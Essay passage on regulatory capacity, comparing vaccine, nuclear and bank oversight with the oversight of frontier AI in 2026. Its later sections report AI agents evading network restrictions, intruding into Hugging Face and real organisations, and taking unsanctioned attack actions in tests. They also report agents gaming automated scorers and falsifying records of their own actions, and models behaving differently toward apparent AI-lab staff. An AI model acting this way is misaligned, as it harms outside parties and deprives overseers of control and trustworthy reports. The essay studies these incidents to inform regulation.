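Downer's argument from hands-on knowledge supports delegation better than the argument from the limits of testing. Hands-on knowledge gives the manufacturer a real advantage over the regulator, but the limits of testing apply to both, because Boeing can't run a 114,000-year test either. And if the evidence that jetliners are safe is their service record, a regulator can collect that record without helping to design the aircraft.

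Testing is also much better at exposing danger than at proving safety. If a fault appears in one trial out of ten, 30 trials will reveal it about 96 percent of the time. A regulator can therefore reject a design that fails in an afternoon of testing, even if it can't confirm a billion hours of safe operation. A Boeing test pilot learned from a single simulator session in 2012 that a false MCAS activation could be catastrophic.

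### Vaccines after the Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955 researchers reported that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a large trial. The US Public Health Service issued requirements for the vaccine and licensed six manufacturers. Within days its Laboratory of Biologics Control was releasing lots (batches) of vaccine. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the laboratory released most lots after reading the manufacturers' records. It had finished its own cell-culture tests for live virus on about half of them and its monkey tests on only six.

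Manufacturers used formaldehyde to kill the virus in Salk's vaccine, but live virus survived in some lots from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company. By 26 April officials knew of six cases of polio among children who had received Cutter's vaccine, and the company recalled all of it. The early figures left little doubt that the vaccine was the source.

| | Cutter | Four other makers |
|---|---|---|
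| People vaccinated | 409,000 | 4,985,000 |
| Polio cases within a month | 69 | 44 |
| Cases per 100,000 people | 17 | Under 1 |

In 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. The FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* gives a later total of more than 260 cases, which is higher partly because vaccinated children infected other people. The review article *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 200 people were permanently disabled and ten died.

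Companies had to report only on the lots they wanted to sell, which misled the government because officials never saw records of the discarded lots. When investigators combined all the manufacturers' records, they found that live virus had often survived treatment that should have killed it. According to Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book on the incident, the makers themselves didn't completely understand the process.

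The discarded lots mattered because a regulator that sees only the passing lots can't tell how many lots were contaminated to begin with. Suppose a contaminated lot contains one live virus particle per litre and the test uses half a litre. The lot will pass about 61 percent of the time. If one lot in 100 starts out contaminated, about 0.6 percent of the lots that pass will be contaminated, but if one in three does, the figure is about 23 percent. Testing three litres would cut the 23 percent to about 2 percent.

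The government's own testing was also poor. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that investigators blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in the Public Health Service's safety tests, and that the Surgeon General had found no evidence of deliberate shortcuts at Cutter. In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, had seen Cutter samples paralyse monkeys. Her warning didn't reach the committee that advised on licences, so the regulator had some of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it.

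After the incident, the Public Health Service required more sensitive tests, increased its visits to factories and turned the laboratory into a larger Division of Biologics Standards. The division also did its own research, and by 1966 two of its scientists had developed the first effective experimental rubella vaccine. Its successor devised ways to measure the strength of allergy extracts, and a review in the 1980s found about 240 extracts on the market that had no allergenic activity. These scientists could contribute to the field they regulated, which Downer thinks FAA staff can't do. Vaccines are simpler than airliners, however, and expertise didn't make the division a demanding regulator in every respect. The government moved it to the FDA in 1972 after criticism that it had not reviewed whether its products worked, as the FDA had for drugs.

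The lot release rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Biological Products Standards* (2025) still combine company and government testing. The manufacturer must test every lot. The FDA doesn't retest them all, but it can demand samples and records and hold a lot until it is satisfied. The FDA centre responsible for vaccines had more than a thousand staff in the early 2020s, though most did other work, and is funded by both Congress and company fees.

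### Nuclear inspectors and a second set of calculations

The NRC began posting resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has long kept at least two at each site. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without warning, and the company must give them a free office. They watch tests and repairs, read logs and choose which systems to examine. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

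The agency also repeats some of the companies' safety calculations with its own computer programs, a form of confirmatory testing. For a burst cooling pipe, the process is roughly this:

1. The company calculates how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get. For most American reactors the limit is 2,200°F, about 1,200°C.
2. NRC staff or their contractors build a separate computer model of the plant, using the company's data on its pipes, pumps and fuel.
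3. They run the same accident through a program such as TRACE, which the NRC developed to simulate the flow of water and heat.
4. If the results differ by more than they can explain, they question the company and may ask it to change its analysis.

The NRC runs its own checks selectively, usually where a design is new or the safety margin is small. It tests its computer programs against experiments, some of which it has paid for. In 2009 it warned the industry that older fuel programs overstated how well ageing fuel conducts heat and could predict temperatures that were too low. Some of the evidence came from a research reactor at Halden in Norway, which the NRC helped to fund. The agency could find this error without designing a reactor because it needed only fuel measurements and a program to compare with them.

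This capacity is expensive. In the mid-2020s the NRC employed roughly 2,800 people and spent a little under $1 billion a year, though only part of that went to inspection and calculations. It recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, plus hourly charges for reviews.

The NRC had inspectors on site at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but still missed one of the most serious problems in its history. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Late in 2001 NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did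 this largely to reduce the cost to the company. The company had also given the agency false information, and in 2006 agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case.

The NRC's technical staff had identified the danger of cracks in that part of the reactor before anyone found the hole. More knowledge might have helped them recognize how far the corrosion had gone, but the delay came from a choice about costs.

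In a 2017 paper criticizing nuclear regulation, Downer points out that the world had only about 400 commercial reactors before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and that their designs varied much more than those of jetliners. Reactors therefore have too little shared operating experience to confirm predictions of their reliability. Estimates he cites put the historical rate of serious meltdowns at one every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, well above official predictions. At Fukushima, the safety assessments relied on wrong assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could all fail together. A second calculation based on the same tsunami assumptions would have repeated the mistake.

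The short history of reactors is a good reason to doubt claims that a meltdown is too unlikely to plan for, and Downer suggests paying more attention to evacuation and to where companies build reactors. But the company has the same short history to learn from, so that history is a poor reason to leave the calculations to it.

The nuclear industry supplements the NRC's work with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a peer-review body it created in December 1979. In the Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj treats the institute as evidence that competitors can police one another when an accident at one company threatens them all. He also warns that private regulation works only within a system of public authority and verification, which here the NRC provides.

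### The Federal Reserve's own loss models

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors tested whether the 19 largest bank companies could survive a deeper recession. The banks made their own forecasts, and more than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts checked and adjusted them. The supervisors concluded that ten banks together needed about $75 billion in extra capital. By 2012 the Federal Reserve was making the loss forecasts itself.

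Each year the Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. Large banks must send the Fed detailed data on their loans and trading positions. The Fed runs every bank's data through the same models to estimate its losses and income over about two years. The projected fall in a bank's capital helps determine how much capital it must hold. In 2025 the Fed tested 22 banks and projected losses of about $550 billion.

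Because the Fed uses one model for all the banks, a bank can't reduce its stress-test losses just by reporting a lower chance of default for a loan. This avoids much of the problem that Behn and colleagues found in Germany. But the Fed still relies on the banks for facts about their borrowers. For many loans to private companies, its method has started from the bank's own credit rating, converted to a common scale, so some of a bank's optimism can still affect the result. The Fed depends on the banks less than it would if they calculated their own capital, and it can compare ratings across banks to look for this optimism.

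The Fed doesn't need money from Congress to run its stress tests. It pays its costs from its own income and has charged large financial companies for their supervision since the Dodd-Frank reforms. The first year's charges came to about $440 million, which covered far more than stress tests.

The Federal Reserve's best-known recent failure as a supervisor was Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. Under the rules for growing banks, it wasn't due for a stress test until 2024. Testing it earlier might not have revealed the danger, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low. The Fed had the data and the economists to test for a sharp rise in rates, but it built the test around a different kind of crisis.

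For years the Fed kept its full stress-test models private, publishing only general descriptions and, later, examples of the losses they produced. Bank lobby groups sued in December 2024, arguing that rules with such large effects on capital needed public comment. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and to invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to leave banks' existing stress-test capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

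Disclosure lets outsiders find errors, and banks can fairly complain about having to meet a requirement they can't examine. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the disclosure proposal partly for this reason. Public comment can also make a model slow to change. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its stress test in 2001 and then left the equations for mortgage defaults unchanged. The companies were still passing the test in 2008, shortly before the government had to take control of them. The Fed could reduce these risks by updating its models often and varying its scenarios, if it still has the staff to do so.

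### Conditions for keeping the capacity

| | Vaccine lots | Nuclear plants | Bank stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator does itself | Tests samples from some lots | Inspects on site and repeats some calculations | Forecasts every tested bank's losses |
| What it takes from the company | Production records, samples and most test results | Plant data and most calculations | Loan data and some credit ratings |
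| Who pays | Congress and companies | Mostly companies | The Fed's own income and fees from large firms |
| Known failure | Cutter, 1955 | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |

All three regulators can compel companies to hand over data, which seems to be the most important condition. The Cutter case shows that this power has to cover data on failures as well as successes. In the MCAS case, requiring Boeing to report changes would have been more useful than the FAA's right to demand documents.

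Steady funding matters too, and fees provide it without making the agency compete for tax money each year. Fees also make the agency partly dependent on the industry's size, although companies can't take their fees to a more lenient regulator the way they can switch between notified bodies.

Pay is a weaker explanation. The Fed and the NRC can set salaries outside the ordinary civil-service rules, which helps them compete for economists and engineers. But the FAA has run its own pay system since 1996 and still had trouble filling specialist posts.

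Overseeing few companies makes a regulator's work manageable, and slow technical change gives it time to build its tools. Most American reactors belong to two broad types that the NRC has studied for half a century. For newer designs cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, it has had to adapt its programs and borrow others from the Department of Energy. A regulator with the right skills can still fail when it acts quickly. The Public Health Service released the first polio vaccine within days of the trial results, before it had finished testing about half of the lots.

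Aviation meets these last two conditions fairly well. Very few companies make large airliners, and Downer himself argues that airliner designs change slowly. Judged by this comparison, the FAA was a good candidate for its own testing capacity. It lacked fee income and reliable notice of design changes, but Congress could have provided both.

The three American examples show that governments can keep technical skill for decades in fields where companies know their own products better than regulators do. They can't show how much each condition contributes, and they leave out agencies that tried to build capacity and failed.

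### Checking the critical part

None of these regulators tries to know everything the company knows. An aviation engineer told Downer that the alternative to trusting designees was a government organisation "parallel to the existing airframers and engine builders". Similarly, the Cato Institute's *Does Self-Regulation Sufficiently Protect Consumers* objects to staffing an agency to second-guess every design decision. That would be a bad use of money, but the vaccine laboratory, the NRC and the Fed don't do it.

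These regulators pick a few questions on which safety depends and answer them independently, such as whether a vaccine sample contains live virus, how hot a reactor's fuel gets if a pipe breaks, or how much a bank loses if unemployment reaches 10 percent. FDA statisticians do something similar when they rerun a drug company's analysis. For the 737 MAX, the equivalent would have been a simulator test of MCAS with a failed sensor and ordinary pilots.

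Choosing the right things to test is harder. The Fed had a capable model but used it to test for the wrong kind of crisis, and the FAA didn't know that MCAS had become critical. Familiarity with the technology helps, and FAA staff could use what they learn from talking to engineers to decide what to test as well as whom to trust.

A regulator can also find critical questions in data that no single company can see. Investigators in 1955 learned how unreliable the virus-killing process was by pooling the records of all the makers. A regulator can do the same with accident reports and component failures from different airlines. This advantage mostly disappears when there are only one or two companies or when the whole industry shares a blind spot.

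### Whether delegation erodes skill

Staff figures from the FAA fit the idea that an agency loses skill as it delegates. The agency had 3 designees per certification employee in 1980 and 11 in 1992. If supervising each designee took two hours a week, that work would have grown from 6 hours per employee to 22, more than half of a 40-hour week. An engineer would then have had much less time to examine designs, even if she had forgotten nothing. Downer recounts that the National Research Council pushed the agency further in this direction in 1998 by recommending that FAA engineers concentrate on manufacturers' design teams and processes instead of looking for problems in specific designs.

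In 1980, when the ratio was still about 3 to 1, the National Academy of Sciences found that FAA staff already lagged far behind industry engineers. The steep rise in delegation came later, so it can't have created the gap, though it may have widened it. The FAA also delegated most in the fields where its staff knew least, but that would be true whether their lack of knowledge caused the delegation or resulted from it. Finding out which came first would require testing the same engineers' skills before and after the agency handed over their work, and the FAA's staffing records don't measure those skills.

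A government can rebuild expertise after a failure, as it did with the vaccine laboratory, which became a stronger testing and research organisation once officials gave it the staff and a reason to use them. The UK has tried to build testing expertise for frontier AI from scratch through its AI Security Institute.

Agencies can also lose skill without delegating anything. In October 2025 the Fed announced that it would cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent, to roughly 350, by the end of 2026. The cuts affect more than the people who run the stress tests, and bank examiners at the regional Reserve Banks are a separate workforce. But the Fed is planning these cuts while it proposes to explain its stress-test models in public, answer comments on them every year and keep them ahead of the banks.

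## Frontier AI: what developers and outside testers have each found

The vaccine laboratory, the NRC and the Federal Reserve had decades to learn which questions were worth investigating themselves. Frontier AI is much newer. Its developers hold far more information than outsiders, but in 2026 two leading developers overlooked serious problems that appeared in their own records. Neither the developers nor outsiders could answer some important questions.

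### What only the developer has

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has agreed to share some internal resources with a few outside assessors. The company's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes training data, source code, saved versions of models, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers who did the work.

| What the developer has | What it can do with it | Type of gap |
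|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | Trace a behaviour to its source | Access |
| Versions of the model saved during training | Find out when a behaviour appeared and go back to before it did | Access |
| Records of internal tests and use | Find rare failures among thousands of runs | Access |
| Computing power | Repeat tests many times and train models as experiments | Money |
| Staff who built the model | Explain how they trained it and what went wrong | Knowledge, and access to people |

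In February 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model in training was learning to fool its scoring system. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later test of whether flawed training tasks cause worse behaviour. Staff trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models had cheated on, or could have. In simulated hacking tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

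This experiment shows the developer's advantage at its strongest, because an outsider couldn't have run it without Anthropic's collection of flawed tasks. But Anthropic was testing its own explanation on its own models, and it interpreted the result as a sign that its earlier precautions had worked. Someone with less at stake should repeat the experiment, but would need Anthropic's help.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They say such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. In one exception, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report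 on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they found ways around both restrictions. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

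OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
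- **4 to 7 July:** the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 and 20 July:** another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion.

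OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The company had asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

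Hugging Face had the skill to work out quickly what had happened in the attack without access to OpenAI's models or records, but it needed OpenAI to find out who was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They correctly concluded that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but couldn't tell which model it used. The company first tried commercial frontier models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model that anyone can download and run.

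After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that by the next day staff had found six runs, dating back to April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open without either company knowing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, in tests built by the same partner.

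Anthropic took about a day to find breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so it had the necessary data and skill. It had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random check of one run in ten would have missed all six about half the time.

In both companies, as at Boeing with MCAS, the people making decisions lacked information the company held. A maker's superior knowledge is much less useful if it never reaches the people who run the tests or respond to the alerts.

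These cases probably make developers look more ignorant than they are, because a problem that a company catches in time attracts less attention. OpenAI's own tests have caught at least one such problem before release. OpenAI had reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the next Astra model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, and OpenAI decided not to release it, ITPro reported.

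California sued OpenAI in October 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims and OpenAI has not published its own count, so we can't yet use the figure of 80 to judge how often the company's tests go wrong.

### The UK government's hacking tests

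The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and built harder tests as the models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By 2026 its test suite had 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks.

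| Model | Developer | Expert-level tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

AISI also gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network. The model completed all 32 steps in two of them, and was the second model to do so. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability, since two successes are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. But they show that the model can do it, which is mainly what a regulator needs to know when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

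AISI needed computer security experts to build these tests, but it didn't need to know how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. It could also run the same tests on rival companies' models, whereas a developer can't normally test a competitor's unreleased model. Its expertise is useful only as long as it has access, though, because it often tests models with the filters that block hacking requests switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

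AISI also made a mistake much like the developers'. In August it confirmed that agents in one of its tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions, including attacks on real people and organisations. The agents' instructions had named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that AISI knew of no real-world harm. According to OpenAI, Sol was involved in two of the 19 actions.

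AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the live internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given those choices. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring that can stop an agent when it goes beyond its task. The finding that a model can cross limits it has been given is important, but the government's testers exposed outsiders to the risk while making it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all lacked a reliable way to stop an agent as soon as it left its assigned task.

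### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked three outsiders to study the Hugging Face intrusion. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their inquiry is a good test of whether outsiders can understand what a developer's system has done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two days at the company in late July and two more visits in August at OpenAI's invitation, six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

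The quality of their work depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check the new set's completeness, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. This check takes access and patience but little knowledge of how to build the product, as does the comparison of invoices that TÜV Rheinland never made at PIP.

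The team also worked out roughly when the agents had taken each action, which OpenAI had said wasn't feasible in the time available. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

In its summary, OpenAI calls agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary cause of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI also describes agents reasoning at length about the scorer and drew on the outsiders' work for its own report.

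Only OpenAI's records of earlier tests could show that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

The biggest obstacle for the investigators was the volume of material. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If they averaged one million tokens each, one person reading at normal speed would need more than 30 working years to get through them. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and described three problems with this:

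- The AI agents made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time, and probably others that it never caught.
- They tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its behaviour look more innocent or more impressive than it was.
- About 5 percent of the agents in the intrusion had themselves run on Sol, and the team couldn't rule out that Sol misled them.

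Wijk and colleagues thought that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time they had. Everyone who has to check these systems is now short of human reading time. OpenAI's own staff can't read 30 years of transcripts, and the company says it is spending more on AI monitoring. Hugging Face also relied on AI to analyse its logs.

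Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified accounts of some of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The team found only small, obvious trials but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Regulators have always had to worry that a company or its employees might falsify test data, but in this case the product itself falsified the records.

Downer would expect newcomers to be unfamiliar with the system, and the team sometimes was. For example, until their third visit they thought a name one agent had chosen for itself referred to a phase of a project. They corrected the mistake by spending more time with the data. They also couldn't question the main model, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

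In a thread copied by The Code, Greenblatt later wrote that the team had gained "some understanding" of events and a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned on important topics, but that he expected this kind of work to get harder. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". The team had also acknowledged that it was incomplete. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential information from the report, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the company's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. Wijk and colleagues wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their editorial decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full inquiry into the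 causes of such an incident could take weeks or months.

The investigation is strong evidence that outsiders can understand a developer's system well enough to examine it. Three people produced a detailed account in six days, and most of the limits they described came from time, data and the tools they had for reading. But they were among the most experienced outsiders available, and OpenAI's staff answered their questions willingly. A government agency would have to hire people like them, and it might face a less forthcoming company.

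### Answers that depend on who is asking

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models can respond differently depending on who seems to be asking, which is a problem for both developers and outside testers. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent user. Krywko reports in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. But when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical.

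Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. He told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

If models are more careful with people who seem to work at AI labs, a developer's own staff may see behaviour that ordinary users don't, which would weaken the argument that the maker should do the testing. Outside testers have the same problem if the model identifies them as testers, but both they and the developer could pose as ordinary users. The colleges in Gujarat got accurate readings by arriving unannounced, and AI testers need some equivalent.

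Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of having detected a test. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling would at least show whether a model behaves the same in ordinary use as in tests. The developer holds the records of that use, so an outside tester would again need access.

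### Does an auditor need a copy of the development team?

Chiodo also told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit the work of a role the audit team lacks. If he is right, a government would need something close to a second AI lab to oversee the first, which would support the claim that the state can't acquire the knowledge at a reasonable cost.

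The 2026 evidence doesn't support the claim in this general form. AISI measured hacking ability with security specialists, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed most of a very complicated incident with a team of three. Having every role isn't sufficient either, since OpenAI and Anthropic have all of their own roles and both missed serious problems.

Chiodo's claim is more plausible for audits of the training process. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of how training produced the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's experience suggests how specialised that work is. In the spring of 2026 its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, so in April they stopped all changes for about a month. They found problems with more than 10 percent of the task sets in use. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated monitors.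 An auditor without experience of training models would have had trouble telling whether the reviewers or the monitors were right.

An audit team could cover these skills without copying the whole company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations could form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack some expertise. One team of specialists could examine training at several companies in turn, so a government wouldn't need a second lab for every developer.

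Chiodo also says that giving auditors a million documents is no different from giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. The OpenAI investigation tested this almost literally. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, and learned a good deal from them with the help of AI. But they also credited their conversations with OpenAI's researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data. Chiodo is right that auditors need access to people, but he underestimates how much they can now learn from documents.

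### Which gap matters for which question

Nobody can split the gap between developers and outsiders into percentages, because its makeup depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | What outsiders mainly lack | Does the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Access to the model without its filters | Largely, if it runs the tests |
| What did it do in a particular incident? | Access to records, and time to read them | It has the records but may not have looked |
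| Why did it do it? | Access to training, computing power and some skill | Partly |
| How will it behave when nobody is testing it? | A reliable method | No, it lacks one too |

Outsiders seem to need extra skill mainly to explain why a model behaved as it did. Even for that, they would first need access to the training data and saved versions of the model, and developers are still uncertain about the answers. At the end of August, Anthropic's researchers couldn't yet say how far their models had realised that they were attacking real systems, or whether the models had knowingly ignored the signs. They were rerunning the models in altered situations and examining their internal workings to find out.

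Almost everything regulators don't know about the last question in the table, developers don't know either. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that an audit can provide, the highest being enough to rule out any significant deception by the company. They think that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the top two aren't yet technically feasible. Better-trained government staff wouldn't change that and, as in the formal models, neither would leaving the tests to the developer.

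Developers and outside testers are both short of staff time. Anthropic couldn't check its training tasks as fast as it made them, and three outside investigators didn't have time to read their transcripts. A regulator would need money for people and computing power, but the computing for six days of analysis cost about $400,000, which a government could afford.

A company can close much of the access gap quickly if it wants to. Within about two and a half weeks, OpenAI raised the number of transcripts available to the investigators from about 285 to about 1,300, and the investigators substantially revised their account as a result.

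## Frontier AI: the rules and access agreements of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but it chose the dates and supplied the records, and no law entitled the investigators to either. During 2025 and 2026, legislators, the White House and developers began to settle such terms in advance. Their arrangements differ in who sets the standard, who tests a model, who judges the results and who may publish them.

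### What the law requires in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. The duties began in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts sets out how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

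The Act leaves the testing to the developer. A company that signs the code also agrees to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe or it cannot find suitable evaluators after searching for them. The second exception echoes the Commission's argument in 2021 that few people yet knew how to audit AI. The company sends its risk assessment to the Commission but publishes a summary only where that would help reduce the risk.

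Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It may evaluate a model only when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would close much of the access gap, and appointing experts gives the Commission skills it lacks. But its own staff will learn little about testing models until they start doing it.

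California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to give the state information about safety but lets them decide how to assess and limit the risks. Companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no official approves the company's rules first. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent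 of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

### Models that regulators haven't heard of

Safety law usually applies when a company sells something. But an AI developer can use a model internally to write code, run experiments and help train its successors for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. People in the field call this internal deployment.

The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the market. Legislators left out models used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model falls outside the rules, but the argument is weaker if the model writes the software that the company sells.

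The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion would not have appeared on a regulator's list of released models. A right to demand documents doesn't help much if officials don't know the model exists. The FAA similarly didn't know about the stronger version of MCAS.

SB 53 partly addresses this. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Boeing had no such duty to volunteer information. But only about seven weeks passed between the first sign of trouble in OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face's disclosure, so the episode could fit between two quarterly reports. The summary also covers only what the company has noticed. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents has a similar limit, since OpenAI at first didn't know that its agents were responsible.

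### Voluntary steps in Washington

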